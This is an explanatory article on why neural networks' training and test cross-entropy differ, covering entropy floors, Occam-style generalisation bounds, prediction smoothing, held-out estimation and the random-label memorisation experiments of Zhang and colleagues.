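# Training and test cross-entropy in large neural networks: why they differ and what generalisation bounds can show

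## Cross-entropy on the training data and on new data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program runs it on examples with known answers, measures how badly it predicts those answers, and changes the weights in small steps to lower that measure. Cross-entropy is the usual measure when the network chooses among a fixed list of answers, as an image classifier or a language model does. Training can make the cross-entropy very low on the training examples, but people want the network to predict well on new examples, where the cross-entropy may be close to the training figure or many times larger.

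### From logits to nats

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories (aeroplanes, cats, trucks and so on). A classifier for it takes in the colour values of an image and puts out ten raw scores, one per category. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, so a last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

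p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(k) is the logit for class k and K is the number of classes. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. A language model computes probabilities in the same way. Its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, often around 50,000 of them, and its input is the text so far.

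The cross-entropy on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9, 0.693 if it was 0.5, and 6.91 if it was 0.001. These values are in nats; logarithms to base 2 would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because the probability of the correct answer can be arbitrarily close to zero. Its lower limit is zero, which finite logits approach but never reach. It is also called log loss or negative log-likelihood. The chapter *Softmax Regression* in Dive into Deep Learning explains that minimising it amounts to choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

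Random guessing gives each of K classes probability 1/K, so its cross-entropy is ln K, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes and about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000. A new network starts near this level. In *MNIST with PyTorch*, a Calvin University course notebook, students explain why a classifier of handwritten digits begins training at a loss of roughly ln 10. It does so because its first logits are all about equal and carry no information about the digits. A network can do worse than guessing if it is confident and wrong often enough.

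### Training loss, test loss and the gap

The training cross-entropy is the average cross-entropy over the n examples used in training. The test cross-entropy is the expected cross-entropy on a new example from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test cross-entropy minus the training cross-entropy.

"The same source" means that training examples and new ones are drawn independently from a single, unknown probability distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical study of why networks generalise, regard this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. They add that generalisation is puzzling even under ideal conditions, where training and test data do come from the same source.

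Because the distribution is unknown, the test cross-entropy is also unknown, so people estimate it by averaging the loss over examples held out of training. This estimate has sampling error, which *Understanding the Behaviour of the Empirical Cross-Entropy Beyond the Training Distribution* (Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega, 2019) distinguishes from the gap between training and test cross-entropy. With 10,000 held-out examples whose individual losses have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error is 0.01 nats.

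Cross-entropy also differs from classification error, which is the fraction of examples on which the network's most probable class is wrong. Much of the classical theory concerns error, and results about one do not automatically apply to the other. If the network's top choice is wrong, the correct class has probability at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the cross-entropy divided by 0.693, and a test cross-entropy of 0.19 guarantees an error rate below 28 per cent. A low error rate does not guarantee a low cross-entropy, because a network may make few mistakes but have a very large loss on each.

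*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows how far training and test cross-entropy can differ in real networks. Balsubramani trained Wide-ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers, which are rules for turning the slope of the loss into a change of weights: stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Adam and Lion. Lion reached the lowest training cross-entropy, between 0.000006 and 0.00035 nats, but it also had the widest gap between training and test cross-entropy, 0.52 to 0.58 nats, against 0.18 to 0.32 for the other two. Its test cross-entropy was the highest of the three, yet its test error, the share of test images it misclassified, was no higher than Adam's. Larger logits can produce this pattern, since they increase the loss on each mistake without adding to the number of mistakes.

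### The entropy floor

Some answers do not follow from the input. A sentence that begins "She ordered a cup of" may go on with tea or with coffee, and a perfect model of English would still have to spread its probability over both. Suppose that for a given input the true probabilities are p(y) and the model's are q(y). The expected cross-entropy on that input splits into two sums:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

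The first sum on the right is the entropy of the answer. It depends only on the data, not on the model's weights, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses for text. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Averaging over inputs shows that test cross-entropy is the irreducible entropy of the data plus the model's average divergence from the true distribution.

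Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and for every input one of them occurs 90 per cent of the time. The entropy of the answer given the input is 0.325 nats. A model that gives the common answer probability 0.9 has exactly this cross-entropy on new examples. A model that gives it probability 0.99 is overconfident, and its cross-entropy is 0.145 nats higher, at 0.470. A network that has memorised its training examples and gives each recorded answer, common or rare, probability 0.999 has a training cross-entropy of 0.001 nats. Its cross-entropy on new examples is at least 0.325, as it is for any model, so its generalisation gap is at least 0.324.

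The same subtraction works for any data. Test loss is never below the entropy, so the gap between test and training loss is at least the entropy minus the training loss. A training loss near zero on uncertain data is therefore a sign of memorisation. (With very few examples, even the true probabilities can by chance give a loss somewhat below the entropy, but this effect averages out as the sample grows.) In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to measure memorisation. They trained language models on strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random, which have no pattern to learn and whose entropy follows exactly from the size of the vocabulary. Any reduction in training loss below that entropy comes from information about the particular strings.

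The test is much weaker on photographs. A clear picture of a truck leaves little doubt about its label, so the floor is close to zero and a tiny training loss is not by itself evidence of memorisation.

For text, the floor is well above the loss a memorising network could reach on its training data, but its exact height is uncertain. A model's loss does not show how much of it is inherent in the text and how much is due to the model's own shortfall, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out. One way to estimate the floor is by extrapolation. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 predicts a language model's loss from its number of weights N and number of training tokens D by the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The constant E is the loss that remains as N and D grow without limit, and it serves as an estimate of the text's entropy. The original fit put E at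 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, obtained 1.89 in a version of its analysis that keeps five outlying training runs. The two estimates differ by about 0.2 nats, so extrapolation locates the floor only roughly.

Every model's test loss is an upper bound on the entropy, so another approach is to use the best available model, which gives the tightest bound. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the loss per character of four models as the amount of preceding text grew. On web text the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, though on poetry it seemed to flatten. The entropy of English may therefore be lower than estimates from short contexts suggest.

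*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) defends a formula whose limit is almost zero. It argues that a long context practically never occurs twice in a finite dataset, so the next token within the dataset is certain and its conditional entropy is zero. This is correct about the dataset, and it explains why a large enough lookup table could reach zero training loss. But it does not show that the next token of a new document is certain, and the floor under test cross-entropy depends on new documents.

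### Two forms of the puzzle

A model is overparametrised if it has far more adjustable weights than training examples. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) uses "interpolator" to mean a setting of the weights with zero training error. A classifier with such weights labels every training example correctly, but its cross-entropy on those examples stays slightly above zero. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data.

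Image classifiers usually train for many epochs and end up interpolating the training data, or very nearly so. Balsubramani's Wide-ResNets had 1.47 million and 5.85 million weights and trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images. With momentum, they finished at a training cross-entropy of about 0.001 nats and a gap of about 0.19. The test loss was therefore about two hundred times the training loss, but less than a tenth of the 2.30 nats expected from uniform guessing. These networks predict well despite fitting the training data almost perfectly, which Sterkenburg and colleagues, following common usage, call benign interpolation. In older statistical thinking, such a close fit is a symptom of overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted accidents of the sample at the expense of prediction.

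*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces this behaviour with a polynomial of degree 150 whose higher-order terms carry heavier penalties. The polynomial can fit pure noise, yet it gives a reasonable curve when the data have structure, so the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. Wilson specified the polynomial's penalty in advance, but nobody does this for a network, so researchers still have to find out what plays the same role there.

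During pretraining, large language models typically read most of their text only once or a few times, and their training loss never gets near zero. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical loss of about 2 nats per token, compared with about 11 at chance level. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. The paper divides test loss into three parts: the entropy of the text, the amount by which training loss exceeds that entropy, and the generalisation gap. When models train for few epochs, the generalisation gap is "extremely small" compared with the other two parts.

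The training procedure partly explains the small gap. During a single pass over the data, the training program computes the loss on each batch of text before using that batch to adjust the weights, so the logged loss is a loss on new text. But Finzi and colleagues define the gap using the finished model's loss on text that has already shaped its weights, and this gap could in principle be large. The remaining question is why it stays so small, and why it does not come to dominate the test loss as models grow and the other reducible part shrinks.

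Whether such models are overparametrised depends on what counts as an example. Finzi and colleagues use an estimate that training makes the best use of computing power at roughly 20 tokens per weight. Some models are trained on far more tokens per weight. Morris and colleagues cite one with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per weight. These models are not overparametrised if each token counts as an example, but the tokens in a document are not independent draws. If each document counts as one example, modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than examples.

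### Why a held-out set is still needed

Some interpolators predict well on new data, and others do no better than chance. A lookup table that stores every training image with its label, and gives all ten classes equal probability for any other image, has a training loss of zero and a test loss of 2.30 nats on images it has not stored. Researchers have also trained ordinary networks to fit randomly assigned labels, where no model can predict new labels better than chance. Training loss alone is not enough to distinguish these models from a network that has learned to recognise the objects in the images.

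Training loss and held-out loss can move in opposite directions even within one training run. *MiniGPT* (2026) describes a small language model whose training loss fell from 1.10 to 0.61 between step 1,750 and the end of training at step 5,000, while its loss on held-out text rose from 1.48 to 1.71.

The average loss on the training data tends to underestimate the loss on new data, because training chose the weights to make that average small. Held-out examples had no influence on the weights, so their average loss is not biased downwards. That bias appears when the held-out loss is used to choose between versions of a model. The MiniGPT project selected its version from step 1,750 because the held-out loss was lowest there, so its figure of 1.48 is slightly too low. An unbiased estimate would require a third set of text that had no part in the selection. A generalisation bound is meant to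 remove the need for extra examples by adding to the training loss a penalty large enough to cover the gap between it and the loss on new data.

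## What a generalisation bound states and what it assumes

A generalisation bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability over the random draw of the training set, test loss is at most training loss plus a penalty. Proving the simplest bound that applies to trained networks takes two steps. The first proves a bound for a single model chosen before the training set is drawn, and the second extends it to every model that training might have produced.

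### One model, fixed before the data

Suppose someone chooses the weights of a network h before seeing any data and then measures its loss on m examples. Write L(h) for its test loss and L̂(h) for its average loss on the m examples. The examples had no influence on h, so each of the m losses is a random draw with expectation L(h), and their average usually lies close to L(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average lies far below. If the loss always falls within an interval of length Δ, then for any positive t

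Pr[L(h) ≥ L̂(h) + t] ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²)

To prove the inequality, let d(i) be L(h) minus the loss on example i, so that each d(i) has expectation zero, and let D be the sum of the m values d(i). We need to bound the probability that D is at least mt. For any positive number s, this equals the probability that exp(sD) is at least exp(smt). A positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its expectation divided by that level, so the probability is at most E[exp(sD)]/exp(smt). Because the examples are independent, E[exp(sD)] is a product of m expectations, one per example. Because each loss lies in an interval of length Δ, each of those expectations is at most exp(s²Δ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(ms²Δ²/8 − smt), and taking s = 4t/Δ² gives the inequality.

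Now set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + Δ·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

For the error rate, the loss on one example is either 0 or 1, so Δ is 1. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0068, or about 0.7 percentage points. The probability is over the draw of the examples, because the measured loss varies from sample to sample while the test loss of a fixed model is constant. Seldin (2025) repeats this point at each bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

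### Why a trained model needs the union bound

Suppose 1,000 classifiers each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62 per cent. The best performer will therefore probably have a training error of zero, but its test error will be one half. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition on the strength of one trial shot each. The more poor archers there are, the more likely one of them is to make the best shot by luck.

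Training likewise chooses among a vast number of possible weight settings. The proof above fails for the chosen network because its weights depend on all the training examples together. Changing one training image changes the weights and therefore the losses on all the other images, so the trained network's losses on the training examples are not independent draws with expectation L(h).

The way round this is to prove the bound for every possible model at once, so that it holds for whichever one training selects. The tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Before seeing the data, give each model h a non-negative weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. This is the prior. Then allow model h a failure probability of P(h)δ instead of δ, which means choosing its penalty t(h) so that

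exp(−2m·t(h)²/Δ²) = P(h)δ

The probability that any model at all exceeds its own penalty is at most the sum of P(h)δ over all models, which is at most δ. Solving for t(h) gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model h simultaneously,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + Δ·√((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/(2m))

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues prove the bound in this form in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). Theorists call it an Occam bound, as *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) does, because a sensible prior gives simple models more weight. Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget" that the prior divides among the models. A model with a large share gets a small penalty, and since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, most models must have a small share and a large penalty.

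If there are M models and P(h) = 1/M for each, the term ln 1/P(h) is ln M. Searching through a million models instead of one adds only 13.8 to the numerator under the square root. The term becomes large for neural networks because the number of possible weight settings is exponential in the number of weights.

### Description length and vacuous bounds

A natural way to choose the prior is to fix a code in advance, meaning a rule for writing networks as strings of zeros and ones in which no string is the beginning of another. A network that takes b bits to write down gets weight 2^(−b). These weights add up to at most 1, and ln 1/P(h) is b ln 2, or about 0.693b. The code covers every network that can run on a computer because, as Lotfi and colleagues point out, a stored network always has a finite size.

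This example uses 50,000 training images, δ = 0.01 and the error rate as the loss. For a network that takes 10,000 bits to describe, ln 1/P(h) is 6,931 and ln 1/δ is 4.6. Their sum divided by 100,000 is 0.069, and the square root of that, 0.26, is the penalty. If this network makes no mistakes on the training images, the bound on its test error is 26 per cent, while guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90 per cent. For a network that takes 10 million bits, the penalty is 8.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is true but tells us nothing about the test error.

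Such a bound is vacuous. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, use the word for any bound that implies a test loss no better than that of guessing random labels. For networks stored in the ordinary way, the bound is far above this threshold. The smaller of the Wide-ResNets in Balsubramani's experiments has 1.47 million weights, which take 47 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, so its penalty would be about 18. Other kinds of bound can be much looser. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, evaluated two existing bounds on a ResNet-18 image classifier whose measured test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.84 per cent. The bound that divides the space of images into regions gave 90.6 per cent, and the one that depends on the sizes of the weights gave about 4 × 10²¹ per cent.

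These networks all predict well, so a vacuous bound is not evidence of poor generalisation. By the theorem, a short description and a low training loss are together enough for a low test loss, but a network with a long description may or may not generalise.

When the training error is exactly zero, a more direct argument gives a smaller penalty. A fixed model with test error ε gets all m examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to P(h)δ and applying the union bound as before shows that a 10,000-bit network with no training mistakes has a test error of at most 13 per cent, half the earlier figure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty is smaller because this argument only has to rule out a bad model making no mistakes on the sample by chance, rather than estimate every model's error accurately.

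With ten classes, this version of the bound becomes vacuous once the description reaches about 166,000 bits, which is also the number of bits needed to write out 50,000 arbitrary labels at 3.32 bits each. A network with a longer description might contain nothing except the list of labels. If a network with a shorter description fits all the labels, they must follow some pattern that the network has captured, because its description is too short to store an arbitrary list.

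### Independent examples and an honest prior

The proof uses independence when it splits one expectation into a product of m expectations. If the examples are dependent, m is larger than the effective number of independent examples. Suppose the 50,000 images are frames from 500 videos, 100 from each, and the frames within a video are almost identical. The number of independent examples is then about 500, and the penalty for the 10,000-bit network grows tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.6. Tokens within a document are also dependent, so Lotfi and colleagues treat a whole document as one example, which makes m much smaller than the number of tokens.

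The prior must not depend on the examples that enter the bound. Otherwise, one could wait until training had finished and give the trained network a prior weight of 1, which would make its penalty 0.0068 whatever its size. The same could be done for a lookup table of the training images, which does no better than chance on new images, so the bound would be invalid. Inventing a code after training that gives the trained network a very short name makes the same mistake. A subtler case arises when people adopt an architecture because it worked well on CIFAR-10. A prior built around that architecture already contains information from CIFAR-10, which the bound does not account for.

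One legitimate way to adapt the prior is to train first on part of the data, build the prior around the result, and count only the remaining examples in m. Bazinet and colleagues do this with half of the CIFAR-10 training images for one of their bounds. Another is to include every choice in the description. If someone tries 100 settings from a list written in advance and keeps the best, naming that setting takes about 7 more bits, which hardly matters beside 10,000.

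### Why cross-entropy breaks the bound

The remaining assumption is that the loss lies in an interval of known length Δ. Classification error satisfies this, but cross-entropy does not because it has no upper limit.

Suppose one photograph in a million shows a flying boat, whose correct label is "aeroplane", and the network classifies it as a ship with near certainty. If the network gives "aeroplane" a probability of e^(−B), its loss on that photograph is B nats. With probability 0.95, a training sample of 50,000 images contains no flying boats, and the training loss then does not depend on B. But flying boats still add B divided by a million to the test cross-entropy, which is 10 nats if B is 10 million and 10,000 nats if B is 10 billion.

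No penalty calculated from m, δ and P(h) can cover this, because a large enough B will exceed any such penalty. The bound would fail in 95 per cent of samples, but the theorem permits failure in only 1 per cent. The problem arises even for a single network fixed in advance, so selection does not cause it. Flying boats change the error rate by only one in a million.

One solution is therefore to bound the error rate instead of cross-entropy. This gives a guarantee about how often the network's top choice is wrong, but not about the probabilities it assigns. Applications that depend on those probabilities, such as language modelling, need a different solution.

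### Assumptions about the tails

Instead of assuming a maximum loss, one can assume that very large losses are rare enough, usually by requiring that the loss raised to some power p has a finite expected value. In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024), the penalty shrinks like 1/√m when p is 2, and the rate approaches 1/m as p grows and the loss becomes effectively bounded.

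Work from 2026 gets by with weaker assumptions by using the fact that losses are never negative. A single enormous loss can pull a sample's average far above its expectation, but no single loss can pull it far below, because a loss cannot go under zero. A bound on test loss only has to guard against a training loss that is too low. Gholamali Aminian used this to prove a bound for finite classes of models. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extended the approach to infinite classes whose richness they can measure. Both results allow p to be anywhere above 1 and up to 2, so they hold even when the variance of the loss is infinite. With p = 2 and one fixed model, the penalty is

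√(2·M₂·ln(1/δ)/m)

where M₂ is the expected squared loss on new data. Replacing δ by P(h)δ, as before, extends this to trained models. If M₂ is 1, the 10,000-bit network has a penalty of 0.53 nats. For smaller p the penalty falls more slowly as data accumulate. At p = 1.5 it takes eight times as many examples to halve it.

Nobody knows M₂, however. In the flying-boat example with B equal to 10 million, M₂ is at least 100 million, yet 95 per cent of training samples contain no sign of this. The expected loss is also at most the square root of the expected squared loss, so someone who knew that M₂ was 1 would know, without any training data, that the test cross-entropy was at most 1 nat. The theorem improves on this only when the training loss is below 0.47 nats, and even then much of the guarantee comes from the assumption about M₂.

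Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, make an assumption about the network instead, requiring its outputs to stay within some limit over all possible inputs. The limit may differ from network to network. (A PAC-Bayes bound covers a distribution over networks rather than a single one.) Limited logits imply a limited cross-entropy, and any actual network satisfies the condition if its inputs are bounded, as the colour values of an image are. But the limit can be very large. Lotfi and colleagues rejected an earlier method of this type for language models because the worst-case loss it relies on grows exponentially with the number of layers.

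### Prediction smoothing

Lotfi and colleagues change the predictions instead. If the network gives a class probability p, the smoothed model gives it

(1 − α)p + α/K

where K is the number of classes and α is a number between 0 and 1. This mixes the network's probabilities with uniform guessing. Every class now has a probability of at least α/K, so the loss on any example is at most ln(K/α). The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the error rate.

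With K = 10 and α = 0.01, the cap is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The smallest possible loss rises from zero to 0.009 nats, because the smoothed model never gives a class a probability above 0.991. The range between them is Δ = ln(1 + (1 − α)K/α), also 6.9 nats after rounding. Multiplying the error-rate penalty by Δ gives the cross-entropy penalty. The table shows both penalties for 50,000 images and δ = 0.01.

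| Description length | Penalty on error rate (chance: 0.90) | Penalty on smoothed cross-entropy (chance: 2.30 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 | 5.7 |
| 10 million bits | 8.3 | 57 |

The 10,000-bit network has a penalty of 1.8 nats, below the chance level of 2.3, so its bound is informative if its training loss is low. At 100,000 bits, the bound on the error rate is still just below chance, but the bound on cross-entropy is vacuous. Cross-entropy is harder to guarantee because the bound depends on the worst possible loss on any example, which is three times the chance level.

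More smoothing lowers the cap but raises the loss on examples that the network gets right. For a 10,000-bit network that gives every training label a probability close to 1, the bound on test cross-entropy is 1.83 nats at α = 0.01, falls to about 1.16 at α = 0.3, and rises for larger α. Lotfi and colleagues count α as part of the model's description, which adds a few bits but lets them choose the best value after training. Bazinet and colleagues train with α = 0.001, which puts the cap at 9.2 nats for ten classes. They also describe an alternative, clamping, which sets a minimum probability directly.

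The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. In the flying-boat example, smoothing with α = 0.01 cuts the contribution of flying boats from 10 nats to less than 0.00001, but the original network's loss is unchanged. Smoothing is easy to apply in practice, so this limitation is a reason to use the smoothed predictions.

### Comparison with a held-out set

When the loss is measured on a held-out set, the trained network counts as fixed in advance, so the calculation needs no union bound. With 10,000 held-out images and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of 1.5 percentage points on the error rate, whether the network takes 10,000 bits to encode or 10 billion. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so a tighter bound is the largest error rate that would still produce so few errors with probability at least δ. If the network misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 images,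 this bound is about 5.5 per cent.

Seldin treats using held-out images to choose among several networks as learning from a small class of models, to which the same bound applies. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks raises the Hoeffding penalty from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points, still far below 26.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, which is a problem for held-out data as well as training data. A held-out set of 10,000 images has a 0.99 probability of containing no flying boat, so its average loss cannot by itself guarantee anything about the expected loss. Smoothing with α = 0.01 limits the loss and gives a penalty of about 0.10 nats, compared with 1.8 nats for the 10,000-bit network and its training data.

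Held-out data also gives tighter bounds in practice. Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of their ResNet-18 by bounding the error of a second network and adding a limit on how often the two disagree. With the second network trained on a random subset of the images and the remaining images held out, the final bound was 17.4 per cent. The best bound based on the second network's own training data was 28.1 per cent. For smoothed cross-entropy, the bounds were 0.69 and 1.42 nats respectively. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) likewise judges the best current bounds for neural networks significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

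A bound computed from training data has a practical advantage when labelled examples are scarce, because none have to be set aside. It also holds for all models at once, so a training program can search for the network with the lowest bound. But researchers study bounds mainly to explain generalisation. Gastpar and colleagues call a held-out set a "post hoc measurement" that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises. They see a meaningful bound as a scientific theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave under many conditions and can guide the design of new ones.

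One theory, based on the prior-weighted bound, is that networks generalise when they fit the data and also have a high prior weight. Wilson emphasises that the penalty depends on the prior weight of the model found, not on how many models the class contains, so a very flexible network can still have a small penalty. Whether this explains real networks depends on whether training finds solutions with short descriptions, even though their weights take up millions of bits when stored in the ordinary way.

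## Memorisation: zero training loss on random labels

A lookup table of the training images has zero training loss but does no better than chance on new images. It is also small compared with a network. For CIFAR-10, the labels take 166,000 bits, and a 64-bit fingerprint of each image, enough to tell it from the others, adds 3.2 million. A network with 1.65 million weights occupies about 53 million bits, enough for fifteen such tables. Even so, training might not produce one. It moves the weights in small steps from a random start, and perhaps it only reaches networks that have learned some pattern in the images.

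### Five versions of CIFAR-10

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training standard image classifiers on five versions of CIFAR-10. One was the original. Another gave each training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes and kept that label fixed throughout training. The other three kept the original labels but altered the images: one shuffled the pixels in the same way for every image, one shuffled them differently for each image, and one replaced the images with random noise of the same average brightness and spread.

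The networks fitted all five versions with the settings Zhang and colleagues had used for the original data. On random labels, the training loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and total training time grew only by a small constant factor. Noise images with fixed labels were quicker to fit than photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels.

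The table shows the percentage accuracy of four networks trained without regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same local feature detectors across the whole image. The perceptrons are plain layered networks with no structure specific to images.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
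|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Test accuracy after training on random labels is necessarily at chance. Test cross-entropy can be much worse than chance, because a trained network, unlike the lookup table, does not give every class equal probability on a new image. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.999, divides the rest equally among the other nine, and is right one time in ten, its expected loss is 8.2 nats, compared with 2.30 for the lookup table.

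ImageNet is much larger, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. When its labels were randomised, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on the training set and 0.11 per cent on the test set, where chance is 0.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any settings for this run and thought tuning would probably bring the training accuracy to 100 per cent. Listing the random labels takes 12.8 million bits, and no rule could shorten the list.

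In intermediate experiments, each CIFAR-10 label had a probability p of being replaced by a random one. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every value of p, while test error rose steadily to 90 per cent as p approached 1. The networks were therefore learning the pattern in the intact labels while memorising the rest.

The penalties in classical bounds shrink towards zero as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that label noise can make this impossible for a valid bound. At p = 0.5, about 45 per cent of the labels are wrong. If new labels contain the same noise, no classifier can have a test error below 0.45, so a network with zero training error has a gap of at least 0.45 however large the training set is. For cross-entropy, the gap is at least about 1.68 nats, the entropy of these labels.

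### Regularisation and size

Regularisation means changing training to discourage overfitting. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, data augmentation supplies randomly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the images, and dropout switches off random parts of the network. If these techniques were the reason networks generalise, removing them should ruin the test results and using them should prevent memorisation.

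Without weight decay and random cropping, the small Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. On ImageNet, removing regularisation lowered test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance. Regularisation usually did not stop networks from memorising random labels. With weight decay, the small Inception and the larger perceptron still fitted every random CIFAR-10 label, and with random cropping the Inception reached 99.93 per cent training accuracy. But AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay at its default strength. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalisation gap.

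The number of weights does not explain the differences in test error either, and architecture clearly has a large effect. The three-layer perceptron has about 5 per cent more weights than the small Inception, and both fit the true training labels perfectly, but the perceptron misclassifies 48 per cent of test images and the Inception 14 per cent.

### How few weights can fit n points

The paper also proves that for any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, and any n target values, some network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights outputs exactly those values. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

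1. Choose d weights that reduce each input to a single number x, with a different number for each training input. Almost any choice works. Sort the inputs so that x(1) < x(2) < … < x(n).
2. Choose n thresholds that fall between these numbers, so that b(1) < x(1) < b(2) < x(2) and so on. Hidden unit j computes max(x − b(j), 0), which is zero for every input before the j-th and positive from the j-th onwards.
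3. Let the output be the sum of w(j)·max(x − b(j), 0) over all units. Only unit 1 is active on the first input, so choose w(1) to give that input its target. Unit 2 joins in on the second input, so choose w(2) to correct the output there. Each further weight corrects one more input without disturbing the earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so d = 2,352. The theorem's network then has 102,352 weights for one output. Ten logits can share the hidden units and have separate output weights, for a total of 552,352 weights, about a third as many as in the small Inception. Since the targets are arbitrary, the correct logit can exceed the others by any margin, so the training cross-entropy can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

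The theorem shows only that such weights exist. That ordinary training finds weights with the same effect is an experimental result.

### What the experiment rules out

Consider the small Inception's two runs without regularisation, one on true labels and one on random labels.

1. The architecture was the same, so the weights could express the same class of functions.
2. The training algorithm, its settings, the images and their number were the same.
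3. Both runs ended with a training error of zero.
4. Test error was 14 per cent after one run and 90 per cent after the other.

Any bound that holds for every data distribution, and whose penalty depends only on the class of networks, the algorithm and the number of examples, has the same value for both runs. On random labels that value must be at least 0.90, except in the small fraction of samples where the theorem is allowed to fail. It is therefore at least 0.90 on true labels too, where it can guarantee only that the network does at least as well as guessing. A better proof cannot avoid this limit, because it follows from what the penalty depends on.

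This covers several standard measures. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is, roughly, how well the class can fit random labels on the given inputs, so Zhang and colleagues had in effect measured it and found it close to its maximum. Uniform stability limits how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced, in the worst case over all datasets, so it too ignores whether the actual labels follow a pattern. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of the work, gives the general rule that a measure with the same value on real and random labels "could not possibly be a good measure of generalization".

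One reply is that the architecture can express a huge class of functions but training reaches only a small, simple part of it. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this reply fails as it stands. If the reachable part were small enough for classical theory to apply, training error and test error would be close, and the networks trained on random labels would have had high training error.

The argument does not apply to penalties that depend on the labels or on the trained weights. Description length is an example, since a network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description than one that fits random labels. Penalties based on the size of the weights or on margins can also differ between the two networks. A bound could instead assume something about the distribution, such as that similar images tend to have the same label. The experiment also leaves open whether networks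 trained on true labels memorise them, because it shows that the ability to reach zero training error is no evidence for or against this.

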